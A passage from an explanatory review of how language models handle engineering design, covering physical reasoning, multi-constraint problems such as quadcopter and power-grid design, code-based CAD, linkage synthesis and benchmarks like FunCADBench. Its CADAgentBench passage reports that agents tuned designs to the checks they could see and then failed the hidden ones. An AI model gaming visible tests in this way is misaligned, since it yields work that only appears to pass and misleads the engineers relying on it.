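| Follow a process from state to state | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Predict the effects of changing one of several linked variables | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
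| Build and reason with a physical model | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weigh trade-offs such as cost against energy use | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Recognise an absurd design | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The models could follow the steps of a described process, but they did much worse at choosing the physics, which required deciding which quantities affected each other and connecting them with real numbers. Heesch and colleagues reported that the physical models were often invented or meaningless. Some of these categories had only four questions, so one answer could change a score by 0.25, and the ranking of the models means little. But no model scored above 0.50 on physical modelling or above 0.63 on linked variables.

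The questions about absurd designs showed how an unjustified assumption can arise. Some described a product with a far too powerful motor, for example, and the right response was to object. Most models accepted designs that would technically work but made no sense for the job. More generally, when the right answer was a plain "no", they tended to expand the use case with requirements that were not in the brief and give a more complicated, wrong answer.

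A forecasting test raised further doubts about how much the models used the physics they were given. The models received 30 readings from a simulated system of three connected water tanks and had to predict the next 10. GPT-4o had a mean squared error of 0.81 with a short description of the tanks and 0.73 with a description of the wrong system. Adding the equations reduced the error to 0.42. A conventional forecasting program with about 5,000 parameters, far fewer than any language model has, had an error of 0.01. Qwen2.5 came close, at 0.012, but it did equally well with the wrong description, so it was probably continuing the pattern in the readings.

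Heesch and colleagues advise engineers to have a language model write a simulation model rather than ask it for such predictions directly. The simulation will calculate the numbers reliably, but the language model must still choose the equations, which was one of its weakest areas in the same study.

### What newer models have fixed

Running code largely prevents arithmetic slips, as the Python result showed in 2025. GPT-4 was already good at choosing standard textbook principles in 2023. Today's reasoning models would very probably solve the beam problem correctly too, because the question contains all the necessary information and a model that checks the turning effects will find its mistake.

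Errors from omitted effects have persisted longer. *CADAgentBench* (Wu, 2026) tested 11 frontier agents on 200 mechanical engineering tasks based on real industrial parts and published standards. Some tasks ask the agent to rebuild a part from a drawing, and others ask it to design a structure that carries loads. The agent can check its work by viewing the part in 3D and running a solver. A separate program then grades the result with load checks the agent has not seen. The best agent scored 75.0% overall, but agents in the design tasks often tuned their parts to the checks they could run and then failed the final ones.

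The 20 mm column could fail in the same way. An agent that can test it only under a centred load may keep removing steel until it just passes, and an off-centre load will then break it. The agent may be able to explain, if asked, that real loads are seldom centred, but it has not applied this in the design. Wu's overall score includes errors in reading drawings, so it does not measure how often agents make theoretical mistakes. Dense drawings remained difficult even with the 3D view.

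Models also still make unjustified assumptions. In VEHBench, some started designing from incomplete briefs. Better reasoning can help a model identify a missing friction coefficient, as GPT-4 did on its second attempt at the coffee cup problem, but it can't determine what a particular car's roof is like. The model can request that information, or give a range and state what it depends on. "Between 0.76 and 1.1 seconds, depending on the cup" is more useful to a driver than a single figure based on a guess.

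A more mechanical safeguard may be enough to prevent the use of formulas outside their range. *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems* (2025) recommends integrating language models more systematically with thermodynamic knowledge, for example through knowledge-based methods, in which a program stores facts and rules explicitly. A similar program for columns could store Euler's formula with its minimum slenderness and block its use for the 289 mm bar. A user would still have to specify that the load was off centre.

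## Satisfying all constraints at once

After choosing the right physics, an engineer still has to find a single design that satisfies every constraint. The cantilever had four constraints and two adjustable dimensions. Wilhelm and colleagues tested a language model on a quadcopter with 34 constraints and a line-following robot with 61. More constraints give a designer more chances to fail, and many of the constraints are coupled.

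### The arithmetic of a long list

Suppose a designer meets each constraint 95% of the time, and success on one has no bearing on the others. The chance of meeting all n constraints is then

P = 0.95ⁿ

which is 17% for 34 constraints and 4% for 61. For an even chance of a feasible design, the designer would have to meet each constraint 98.0% of the time on the quadcopter and 98.9% on the line follower.

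This is only an illustration, because real constraints share variables and so are not independent. A quadcopter that is too heavy will probably fail its constraints on flight time, motor power and payload together, which concentrates the failures in fewer designs. If the same 5% of designs failed every constraint, the other 95% would pass all 34. Constraints that conflict spread the failures across more designs. If each of 20 constraints ruled out a different 5% of designs, no design would be feasible.

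In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how quickly success falls as rules are added in a simpler setting. Fifteen models wrote short texts under one to twelve rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs, and a program checked every rule. With eight rules, the models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of texts. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every rule in less than half of its texts when there were seven. Giving a model five attempts and counting the best one raised the number of rules it could handle by only one or two.

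Failures on different rules were nearly independent, except where the rules depended on the same feature of the text. A text with the wrong number of sentences failed every rule that counted sentences, much as an overweight quadcopter fails every limit that depends on mass. Even so, multiplying the pass rates gives too low an estimate. If eight rules each held 41% of the time, multiplication predicts that all eight would hold less than 0.1% of the time, far below the 5.7% that Vasileva found. Most of the difference probably comes from averaging over models and rules that vary widely, since strong models and easy rules supply most of the complete successes.

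The writing test was also easier than engineering in one respect. A program removed the combinations of rules that no text could satisfy, which was about 98% of all combinations at twelve rules, whereas nobody screens a customer's brief this way.

Physical coupling is easier to see in a power grid. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) had language models set the generator outputs and voltages for grids of 14 to 118 junctions. A designer can check each generator's maximum output and each junction's permitted voltage range one at a time. But the power entering each junction must also equal the power leaving it. The flow along a line depends on the voltages at both ends, so adjusting the voltage at one junction changes the power balance at its neighbours.

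On the 14-junction grid, a small DeepSeek reasoning model kept every generator and 98.7% of the voltages within their limits, but balanced the power at only 7.5% of junctions. Ordinary-looking values usually fall within a simple limit but satisfy a balance equation only by luck. The models in the study scored around 55–60% across all three kinds of constraint, even though their proposed settings could not describe a working grid. These were open models with at most about 32 billion parameters, working without a solver, so the result is better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of what the strongest models can do.

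### A quadcopter on paper

A quadcopter hovers by pushing air downwards with four propellers. The model that Wilhelm and colleagues built gives the power this takes as

P = (mg)^(3/2) / (η√(2ρA))

where m is the total mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), A is the total area the propellers sweep, and η is an efficiency, which they set at 0.55. For a 1 kg quadcopter with four 127 mm propellers, A is 0.0507 m² and the hover power is about 158 W.

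The aircraft has to fly for ten minutes and its electronics draw another 5 W, so it uses about 27 Wh. If only 80% of the battery's listed energy is usable, the battery must be rated for about 34 Wh.

Now suppose the customer asks for 20 minutes. Doubling the battery gives a flight time of less than 15 minutes, because the added mass raises hover power. A typical lithium-polymer battery stores roughly 150 Wh per kilogram, so the second 34 Wh adds about 230 g. Hover power grows faster than mass, and it rises by 36%.

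| Change to the design | Total mass | Hover power | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 kg | 158 W | 10.0 min |
| Double the battery | 1.23 kg | 215 W | 14.8 min |
| Fit 178 mm propellers, ignoring any added mass | 1.00 kg | 113 W | 13.8 min |
| Both, plus 100 g for a larger frame | 1.33 kg | 173 W | 18.4 min |
| As above, with three times the original battery | 1.55 kg | 219 W | 21.9 min |

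Adding more battery to the original aircraft increases flight time to a peak of about 19.7 minutes, when the battery weighs twice as much as everything else. Beyond that point, flight time falls. With these propellers and this type of battery, a designer therefore cannot reach 20 minutes by changing the battery's size alone.

Larger propellers reduce hover power because they move more air at a lower speed, but they need a larger frame. The model limits the propeller diameter to 0.90/√2 times the wheelbase, the diagonal distance between motors, so going from 127 mm to 178 mm propellers increases the minimum wheelbase from 200 mm to 280 mm. Drag in the model grows with the square of the wheelbase, so this change nearly doubles it at a given speed. The larger frame and propellers also weigh more, and an extra 250 g would cancel the saving in hover power. Larger propellers also take more torque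 to turn, so the original motors may not suit them.

The design in the last row of the table reaches 20 minutes, but its motors must sustain 39% more power than in the original design. Each motor draws battery power through an electronic speed controller. In the model, the controller's continuous current multiplied by the battery voltage must be at least the motor's continuous power. Stronger motors may therefore need new controllers, and both add mass. A battery with more cells in series could supply the extra energy, but it would also raise the voltage, which has to stay within the motor's range.

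### Thirty designs from GPT-5.5

Wilhelm and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.5 could resolve conflicts like these by itself. The quadcopter needed eight types of component, with 33 to 96 candidates for each, or about 77 billion combinations. The line follower needed seven types, with 17 to 491 candidates for each, or about 22 trillion combinations. GPT-5.5 received the requirements and the full catalogues, and had to pick one component of each type. Each conversation had one objective, which was the lowest cost, the highest speed or the largest payload. Five separate conversations for each objective and robot produced 30 designs.

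| Robot | Designs | Verified as feasible | At least one violation | Could not be determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 15 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Line follower | 15 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 0 | 23 | 7 |

The designs responded to the objective, and some looked good on cost or speed, but they failed to satisfy the constraints between parts. The quadcopters mostly did not meet the power requirements for motors and speed controllers. The line followers violated limits on the motor's operating point, the electrical system, battery endurance and payload.

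The seven undetermined designs used components whose catalogue entries lacked a property that the check needed. For quadcopters, this was often the motor's continuous power, the amount it can sustain without overheating. GPT-5.5 could reason from other figures, such as peak power, but these can lead to a very different aircraft. For example, with the 127 mm propellers and four motors that can each sustain 50 W and briefly reach 100 W, the hover formula gives a maximum mass of 1.17 kg from the continuous figure and 1.85 kg from the peak. If the aircraft weighs 0.7 kg empty, using the peak figure raises its apparent payload from 0.47 kg to 1.15 kg, which it could lift only until the motors overheated.

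The score of zero calls for serious caution because Wilhelm and colleagues judged the designs with a finished engineering model that they had not shown to GPT-5.5. The catalogues don't specify that 80% of a battery's energy is usable or that η is 0.55. A designer who assumed 90% usable energy would reasonably pick a 31 Wh battery for the ten-minute flight, but it would fail under the finished model. Some of the 23 violations may therefore come from different assumptions. GPT-5.5 also had no access to the solver. An agent that wrote and ran its own checks might do better, though it would still have to decide what to check.

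### Dividing the work with a solver

The proposed remedy takes the final choice of parts away from the language model. Maxwell, de Kleer and colleagues tried an early version in *Preliminary Experiments using LLMs for Design* (2023). They had ChatGPT propose a circuit's components and connections, and used an optimiser to choose the component values.

The simplest example was a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low-frequency signals through and weakens high-frequency ones. It can be built from a resistor R and a capacitor C, and the weakening sets in at a frequency of 1/(2πRC). The target circuit had a resistance of 1,000 Ω and a capacitance of 0.1 μF, which gives about 1,600 Hz. ChatGPT produced the right circuit layout but chose a capacitor ten times too large, which lowered that frequency to about 160 Hz. The optimiser then adjusted both values until the simulated output matched the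 target.

The optimiser was given no limit on current. In one run it returned a resistance of about 0.0097 Ω and a capacitance of about 0.0104 F. Their product is correct, so the output voltage is too, but a real circuit with these values would draw roughly 55 A per volt of input at 1,000 Hz.

An optimiser also can't fix a circuit with the wrong structure. Some of ChatGPT's filters had a disconnected input or an output wired to ground, and no choice of component values would make them work. Maxwell and colleagues prompted ChatGPT ten times with a description of the fault and ten times without one. For most faults, the description made no difference. They had more success with a separate repair program that looked for loose or grounded connections and generated alternatives. ChatGPT did worse on a car's powertrain, where most of its designs were beyond this kind of repair. One had no brake,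 which showed up only in simulation. The fix was to search the component library for something that always slows the car when the driver presses the brake pedal.

More recent models still benefit from leaving the calculation to a numerical solver. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, gave six models 100 engineering problems that have no direct algebraic solution. The models' average error was 77–126% when they answered directly, but 23–30% when they wrote the equation and a starting guess for a standard numerical method to solve.

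The solver reduced the error most in electronics, by 93%. A problem with a diode connected to a 5 V source through a 1,000 Ω resistor shows why. The correct diode voltage is about 0.70 V. Because the current through a diode grows exponentially with voltage, a guess just 0.05 V too high would require a source of about 34 V. In fluid mechanics, where the models could already estimate typical values well, the solver reduced the error by only 7%. The errors that remained with the solver probably came mostly from wrong equations or bad starting guesses.

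Wilhelm and colleagues apply the same division to whole robots. A search program looks up which properties the catalogues list for each type of component, their units, and how often the entries are complete. GPT-5.5 receives this information with the requirements and an example of a finished model, then writes the constraints and objectives, favoring properties that most entries include. The engineer reviewing the result can edit it directly or ask GPT-5.5 for changes, such as adding a missing rule that a motor's shaft must fit its wheel.

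The finished model goes to a constraint-programming solver, which uses the constraints to rule out parts. If no frame in the catalogue is large enough for a certain propeller, the solver can drop that propeller and every combination that includes it, so it can search 77 billion combinations without testing each one. It can't evaluate a component with missing data, though, so it may pass over a good motor because the manufacturer didn't publish its continuous power.

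Another approach is to let the language model do the designing and add an outside check. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026), a structural simulation and a program that checks building codes return their findings to the language-model agents, which revise the design. With the same agents, adding this loop raised the share of results that complied with the code from 56.8% to 98.6%. This suggests that feedback can make up for much of what the model lacks, at least where the rules already exist in a form a program can check. No such rules existed for the robots, so someone had to write the constraints first.

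### What the solver guarantees

The solver guarantees feasible, Pareto-optimal designs only for the model as written, and two engineers may write different models. To measure how much this matters, Wilhelm and colleagues asked an expert to model the line follower from the same requirements and catalogues, without seeing the model that GPT-5.5 had helped to write. The solver then found the Pareto front for each model, and the researchers checked each set of designs against the other model.

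Only 29 of the 69 designs from the expert's model satisfied every constraint in the GPT-5.5-assisted model. Another six might have, but a property of their voltage regulators was missing. Of the 34 designs from the GPT-5.5-assisted model, 7 satisfied every constraint in the expert's model. The models differed most on battery endurance. The GPT-5.5-assisted model allowed for efficiency losses and counted only part of the battery's energy as usable, while the expert's model counted all of it and calculated power differently. They also assumed different wiring between the battery and the motors, which changed which motors were compatible.

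The overlap may look worse than it is because designs on a Pareto front tend to sit at the limits, where a modest change in one assumption can rule out many of them. Neither model is exactly right, and someone would have to build and test the robots to find out which assumptions are closer to reality.

Unseen assumptions probably explain some of GPT-5.5's failures, but are very unlikely to explain all of them. In the cross-check, the expert-model designs faced the same unseen assumptions, and 42% still passed. If GPT-5.5's direct designs for the line follower had been equally likely to pass, the chance of all 15 failing would have been about 0.03%.

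Refining the model changed the resulting designs about as much as changing its author did. The researchers checked designs from earlier versions of the line-follower model against the final version. Version 5, the first with all three objectives, had produced 43 designs. Nineteen of them broke at least one constraint in the final model, and the final Pareto front contained a better design than each of the other 24. Version 6 added drag where the rear of the robot touches the ground, and version 9 used more cautious values for measured constants. Of the 32 designs from version 9, 22 passed the check against the final model.

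The solver gave the same guarantee for every version. An engineer who stopped at version 5 would have had 43 designs proved feasible under that version, 19 of which are infeasible under the later model. The later model is probably more realistic, since its final changes drew on observations of physical robots. But the comparison uses that model as the standard, so it can't show how many of the final designs would work.

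### When nothing fits

Sometimes no design satisfies the brief, as with the 20-minute quadcopter and its 127 mm propellers. A language model can still produce a parts list, and an optimiser that only penalises violations will still return a design. It would be more useful to report that the request is impossible and identify which requirements conflict.

*A Property-Registry Contract for Retrieve-or-Refuse Thermal-Mechanical Lattice Search* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for lattices that satisfy all of a user's constraints at once. Lattices are solids with a repeating pattern of holes that makes them lighter. The system's catalogue combines 1,397 patterns with 19 materials, giving 26,543 candidates. A language model, Gemini 3.5, only translates the user's request into constraints and objectives. An ordinary program then searches the catalogue.

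One request is for a lattice that is at most 15% solid and has a stiffness of at least 100 GPa. Many candidates meet each requirement separately, but none meets both. The system reports the conflict and suggests either raising the limit to 32.6% solid or lowering the required stiffness to 36.5 GPa. A nearest-match search instead returns a tungsten lattice that is 25.7% solid with a stiffness of 81 GPa, which meets neither requirement.

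Conflicts can also involve more than two constraints. In another request, the lattice must be at most 20% solid, with a stiffness of at least 40 GPa and a thermal conductivity of at least 40 W/mK. Any two of these requirements leave at least 67 candidates, but all three together leave none, so checking them in pairs would not reveal the conflict.

The program finds such conflicts by testing every subset of the constraints and reporting the smallest ones that no candidate satisfies. On 64 test requests, it found a valid lattice for all 48 that had one and refused the other 16, as an exhaustive search of a fixed catalogue should. When Yang and colleagues entered the program's printed repair suggestions as new requests, only 107 of 216 worked at first. Rounding caused most of the failures, since a lattice that is 32.503% solid exceeds a limit of 32.5%. Rounding every limit in the looser direction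 made all 216 work.

The engineer still has to choose the repair. In 119 of the 216 cases, two reasonable ways of picking the smallest repair led to loosening different requirements. The program can avoid loosening density or cost if someone marks them as fixed, but it can't determine what the customer cares about.

The method would not transfer directly to the quadcopter. It diagnoses requests with up to eight constraints, which have at most 256 subsets, whereas the quadcopter's 34 constraints have about 17 billion. Other algorithms search for conflicts more selectively, but Yang and colleagues did not need them. A refusal also means only that no lattice in the catalogue satisfies the request, and one outside it might. If Gemini leaves out a requirement during translation, the search will not detect the omission, but an attentive user can, because the system prints its interpretation of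 the request before it returns a lattice.

### Changing one part and protecting the rest

Engineers more often modify an existing design than start from scratch. A good modification achieves its goal without breaking anything that worked before. *EngIntervene* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this with 240 questions about design changes, part of a larger benchmark covering seven fields from robotics to building services. In some questions the model chooses between modifications, and in others it checks a proposed one or suggests its own. Across these and the benchmark's fault-finding questions, each question involves an average of 3.2 categories of constraint, such as safety, clearance and ease of assembly.

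The benchmark has a partial score, which gives credit for each criterion an answer meets, and a strict score, which counts only answers that meet every required condition and contain no critical error.

| Model | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.8% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.0% | 18.3% |

Many of the strict failures came from answers that missed the goal, but answers that reached it often failed other conditions. On questions that also listed conditions to protect, 71 of Claude Opus 4.7's answers met all the goal criteria, and 25 of those failed at least one of the conditions. For GPT-5.4, it was 22 of 65. Models were also weak at looking for new faults. On the 46 questions that explicitly gave credit for this, GPT-5.4 earned about 60% of the credit and Claude Opus 4.7 about 52%.

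Claude Opus 4.7 had a strict score of 46% when it could choose from a list of modifications, but only about 25% when it had to propose a change or check one. The low score for checking is a reason to doubt that a model can review its own work, since checking a change requires the same reasoning about side effects as proposing one.

The strict score probably understates how many of the changes would work, because an answer can fail if it doesn't fully explain why a sound change works. But a language model graded the answers, which were written descriptions, against a list of criteria. No simulation tested them, so a change that reads well could still fail for reasons the list doesn't cover.

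Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models on reference answers from the benchmark. The models became better at recognising components and their functions, but their partial scores on design changes fell, in one case from 43% to 32%. Learning to imitate correct answers did not teach them to follow the effects of a change through the rest of the system, although other kinds of training might.

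## Shaping parts and moving mechanisms

A motor from a catalogue has a fixed shape, but an engineer has to design the shape of a custom bracket or of a lid that must swing open without hitting its box.

### From text to a solid

A language model usually specifies a shape by writing a short modelling program, which design software turns into a solid. This one, in the language of the free design program OpenSCAD, describes a plate 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 8 mm thick, with a 10 mm hole near one end:

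```
difference() {
  cube([100, 60, 8]);
  translate([90, 30, -1]) cylinder(h = 10, d = 10);
}
```

OpenSCAD builds the block, builds a cylinder 90 mm along it, and subtracts the cylinder from the block. A model can also fill in a file of dimensions for a shape that someone has already programmed, as the agent that redesigned the stent did.

According to Stevenson (2026), in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*, early AI tools for 3D modelling turned a picture into a mesh, a surface made of small flat facets. The dimensions were inevitably wrong, which made the meshes unsuitable for mechanical parts. In code-based CAD, a program specifies the dimensions exactly, and an engineer can edit them. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from text and images, describes the aim of code-based CAD as recovering the operations, constraints and dependencies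 that make a design editable.

The plate program is exact but hard to edit. If the customer wants a plate 80 mm long and the model changes only the length from 100 to 80, the cylinder that cuts the hole is beyond the end of the plate. OpenSCAD subtracts it from empty space and returns a plate with no hole, without reporting an error. Defining the hole's position as the length minus 10 mm would have kept the hole on the plate. Fabbaloo's *Text-To-CAD Is Getting More Real, But It's Not There Yet* (2026) calls what is missing "intent", meaning which dimensions matter and how the features relate to each other.

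A shape can also build correctly but fail for reasons unrelated to the program. A 10 mm pin in a 10 mm hole looks perfect on the screen, but a real pin needs some clearance to turn. Two parts of an assembly can even occupy the same space, and many design programs will not flag the overlap unless someone runs a check for it.

### How well models handle shape

In *From concept to manufacturing*, Picard, Edwards and colleagues (2025) tested two models from an earlier generation that accept images, GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA 1.6, with more than 1,000 queries. The tasks included judging whether sketches were similar, generating CAD and assessing whether a part could be manufactured. The models could help with many kinds of design task but showed limits on the complex ones.

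*BenchCAD* (May 2026) separately tested models' ability to write a CAD program from an image, edit an existing program, and answer questions about a part from either its image or its code. The best models still had trouble with small local details, working out which CAD operations produce a shape, choosing suitable parameters, and making an edit without changing anything else.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Stevenson (2026), in *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools on version 2.1 of the benchmark, compared with 0.444 for Fable 5.1 in the same configuration. The 100 core cases in this version include rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings and wiring circuit boards. Stevenson attributes the gain to better geometric reasoning and the ability to inspect and revise work. Both models had tools,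 so access to tools alone can't explain the difference.

Anthropic, which makes both models, had Claude design three electronic devices, including a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) says that models from about a year earlier struggled to design components that fit together. The new prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. This is good evidence about the circuits but weaker evidence about the printed cases, because the claim covers only the circuitry.

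Commercial tools have been less consistent. *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot* describes CAD journalist Grabowski's trials of several in 2026. One, AdamCAD, has a language model write a script that OpenSCAD turns into a part, and lets the user choose the language model. Grabowski asked it for a lock washer, a split ring whose ends are slightly offset so that it acts as a spring.

| Model in AdamCAD | Result |
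|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, with sliders for thickness and other dimensions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faster, but inaccurate |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster, but inaccurate |
| Kimi K2.6 | No result after an hour |

One washer is too little to rank the models, and newer ones have replaced several of them. The test does show that a buyer's results could depend heavily on which model they select from the menu. Grabowski also asked the assistant in Onshape, a web-based CAD system, how thick a selected part should be. It recommended Onshape's thickness analysis tool, and when he asked where the tool was, it gave him a link to the help file. LeoAI and Bananaz are more ambitious products whose makers promise engineering calculations and manufacturing advice. Neither company replied to Grabowski, so he could not test them.

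### Links, joints and lengths

Mechanism synthesis is the design of devices with moving parts, such as windscreen wipers. Engineers usually divide it into two parts. Type synthesis determines how many links (rigid bars) there are and which joints connect them, and dimensional synthesis determines the lengths of the links.

For a flat mechanism with simple hinges, a standard formula gives the number of independent motions:

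M = 3(n − 1) − 2j

Here n is the number of links, counting the fixed base, and j is the number of hinges. A loose bar on a table can slide along, slide across and rotate, and each hinge removes two of these three freedoms. Three bars in a triangle give M = 0, so the frame is rigid. Four bars in a loop give M = 1, so a single motor controls the whole mechanism. Five bars in a loop give M = 2 and need two motors.

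A wiper can therefore use a four-bar linkage. The motor turns a short bar called the crank, a second bar called the coupler passes the motion on, and a third bar, the rocker, swings back and forth with the wiper blade. The base is the fourth bar. The formula doesn't reveal whether the crank can go all the way round, because it ignores the lengths. For that, engineers use the Grashof condition. At least one bar can turn fully relative to the others only if

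s + l ≤ p + q

where s is the shortest length, l the longest, and p and q the other two.

| Crank, coupler, rocker, base | Shortest + longest | Other two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 80, 90, 100 mm | 140 mm | 170 mm | Crank turns fully |
| 40, 80, 90, 140 mm | 180 mm | 170 mm | Crank jams |

The reason is that the coupler and rocker have to bridge the gap between the tip of the crank and the far end of the base. When the crank points directly away from that end, the gap is the length of the base plus the crank. In the first linkage this is 140 mm, and the coupler and rocker can span up to 170 mm. In the second it is 180 mm, which they cannot reach, so the crank can swing through only about 267°.

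A drawing of the second linkage looks as plausible as one of the first, because the bars fit together in most positions. A CAD program will build all four without reporting an error. The fault appears only when somebody does the sum or tries to turn the crank.

A linkage that passes the condition can still be unsuitable. If the 40 mm bar becomes the coupler, it can still turn fully, but neither of the bars attached to the base can, so a motor driving either one would stall. The first linkage's rocker also swings through only about 55°, whereas a wiper in one recent test had to sweep 88°. Shortening the rocker to 57.5 mm and lengthening the coupler to 91 mm would give the required sweep. The linkage would still pass, because its shortest and longest bars would total 140 mm and the other two 148.5 mm.

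### Generating a mechanism for a given motion

A mechanism with four bars is easy to check by hand, but the number of possible designs grows quickly as bars are added. Three recent systems generate mechanisms automatically, each dividing the work differently between the language model and other programs.

Gandarela, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Agentic Planning & Reasoning for Mechanism Synthesis*, have a language model choose both the type and the dimensions of a mechanism. The user supplies an equation for the path that one point of the mechanism should follow. A designer agent writes the mechanism as code for a simulator, choosing the links, joints and lengths together. The simulator runs the code, discards designs that produce errors, and calculates how far the simulated path lies from the target. A critique agent then comments on the design, and the designer revises it.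 The loop ends when the distance is small enough or after a set number of rounds.

Language models have difficulty with long lists of coordinates, so the system uses symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of points. If the points lie on a circle, the agents can compare the formula for that circle with the target instead of reading hundreds of numbers. Gandarela and colleagues found that this helped mainly with larger models and reasoning models. Across the benchmark, feedback and revision produced statistically significant improvements, with gains of up to 90% on individual tasks, though the typical gain was smaller. A mechanism that follows the target path more closely may still have links that are too weak or that hit each other.

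*INGRID* (Jia, Zhang and Chirikjian, 2025) describes a system that concentrates on type synthesis. It designs parallel robots, in which several chains of links connect a base to one moving platform. These robots are stiff and precise, but working out how the platform can move takes specialist mathematics. The system supplies the language model with this mathematics, called screw theory, and with a knowledge base that explains what each expression means physically.

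A screw here represents a rotation about a line, a translation along it, or both. A free object has six basic motions, three rotations and three translations, and each constraint removes one. Suppose the user wants a platform that can rotate in any direction and move up and down. INGRID determines that the chains must block the two horizontal translations, leaving four motions. It then combines the remaining screws to find joints that satisfy those constraints, lists the orders in which the joints can form a chain, and explains the options to the user.

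The combining step can produce joints that are not obvious from the starting list. For example, a rotation about one axis plus a sideways translation is the same as a rotation about a parallel axis somewhere else. So if a chain may rotate about x and translate along y and z, INGRID can give it three separate hinges, all parallel to x. Jia and colleagues report that the system found arrangements not documented in earlier publications. They tested it on three case studies, which is enough to show that the method works but not how often. INGRID also chooses the types and directions of the joints but not the link lengths for a particular load or reach, so much of the dimensional synthesis remains.

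LinkD (Jadhav and Barati Farimani, 2026) is a specialised generative model trained to build flat linkages of up to 20 joints from a target curve rather than a written brief. It adds one joint at a time based on those already placed, much as a language model adds tokens. A second component starts from random noise and gradually refines it into the new joint's position and connections.

A separate program then checks that the positions of the linkage's joints follow from one another, turns the motor through 200 angles, and applies the triangle rule at each one. For the jammed four-bar above, the worst angle would require a triangle with sides of 80, 90 and 180 mm, which is impossible.

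| Method | Share of linkages that pass |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 29.4% |
| Regenerate the whole linkage after a failure, up to 25 times | 96.7% |
| Check each joint and regenerate only that joint, up to 25 times | 99.6% |

Even a model built for linkages got most of them wrong on the first try. Some curves must be consistently harder than others, so Jadhav and Barati Farimani are only partly right to suggest that the failures are mostly random. If every attempt had an independent 29.4% chance of success, at least one of 25 tries would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

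Passing also means only that the linkage moves. The average mismatch with the target curve was 0.121 for the successful single attempts and 0.188 for joint-by-joint checking, on curves scaled to a standard size. The second average includes many harder curves that the first leaves out, and the measure penalises a correct shape that is rotated or reflected. Still, the match is approximate, and an engineer who needs a precise path would have to adjust the link lengths afterwards.

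| System | What the model chooses | What comes from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gandarela and colleagues | Links, joints and lengths, written as code | Target equation, simulator, distance measure, formula-fitting program, store of earlier designs |
| INGRID | Joint types and their order, under supplied rules | Screw theory, knowledge base, the user's choice of motions and joints |
| LinkD | Joints, connections and positions | Target curve, example linkages for training, motion check |

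None of these systems relies on the model to judge whether a mechanism will move. A language model could plausibly use LinkD as a tool, passing it a curve much as it passes constraints to a solver, and then check the resulting mechanism for strength and clearance.

### FunCADBench

A customer is more likely to ask for a clothespin or an alarm clock than to supply a curve. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built FunCADBench to test whether agents can design such things from a plain request that describes the functions and lets the agent choose the mechanism. The benchmark covers 46 families of mechanism, from scissors and a folding wall hook to a combination lock, a coin sorter and a music box.

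That freedom makes testing difficult, because an alarm clock with a falling weight needs someone to raise the weight, while one with a spring needs winding. Each task therefore has a fixed template of what the device must do, and a separate agent finds the handle, button or lid in each design and connects the template to it. A physics simulator then operates the device, and an ordinary program checks whether it passes. A design must pass every functional check and a check for overlapping parts.

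Four agents had one attempt at each family, with up to three hours of working time for building, testing and revising.

| Complexity | Tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Medium | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| High | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 32 | 22 | 19 | 14 |

Fable's lead is probably real. It beat the next agent by ten, while Grok's total varied only between 15 and 18 when it repeated the benchmark in eight independent batches. The gap between Astra and Grok is much less certain. Fable 5.2 might do considerably better than 5.1, given its BenchCAD score, but BenchCAD tests rebuilding a part from a drawing, not inventing one that works.

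All four agents did worst on tasks that depend on contact, where parts catch, slide, lock or let go. In a door latch designed by Grok, for example, the handle withdrew the latch and the door opened, but when the door closed again the latch came to rest on the edge of the metal plate instead of springing into its slot. The design passed 13 of 15 checks. Grok fixed the locking by reshaping the slope of the latch and adding a small shoulder to catch the slot, then cut away part of the faceplate where the latch still overlapped it.

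Repeated use also caused problems. A gripper that Fable designed would have passed a test of a single grasp, because it picked up a block and held it. But the block tipped over on release, and on the second grasp the jaws closed on nothing, registering 0 N when the minimum was 10 N. Fable widened the pads and the support under the block, and reduced the maximum operating force from 50 to 35 N. The second grasp then reached 14.4 N.

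As with the quadcopter, repairs could create new conflicts. In Grok's model of a two-cylinder engine, the crank kept reversing, so Grok fitted a larger flywheel to smooth the motion. The new wheel hit one of the cylinders, and Grok had to move it outwards.

### What the agents needed to succeed

Zhang and colleagues repeated the tasks with different amounts of help for Astra and Grok.

| Help during design | Astra | Grok |
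|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Full set of tests, reporting only pass or fail | 0 | 8 |
| Full set of tests, with detailed results | 22 | 19 |
| Detailed results, but no images | 20 | 18 |

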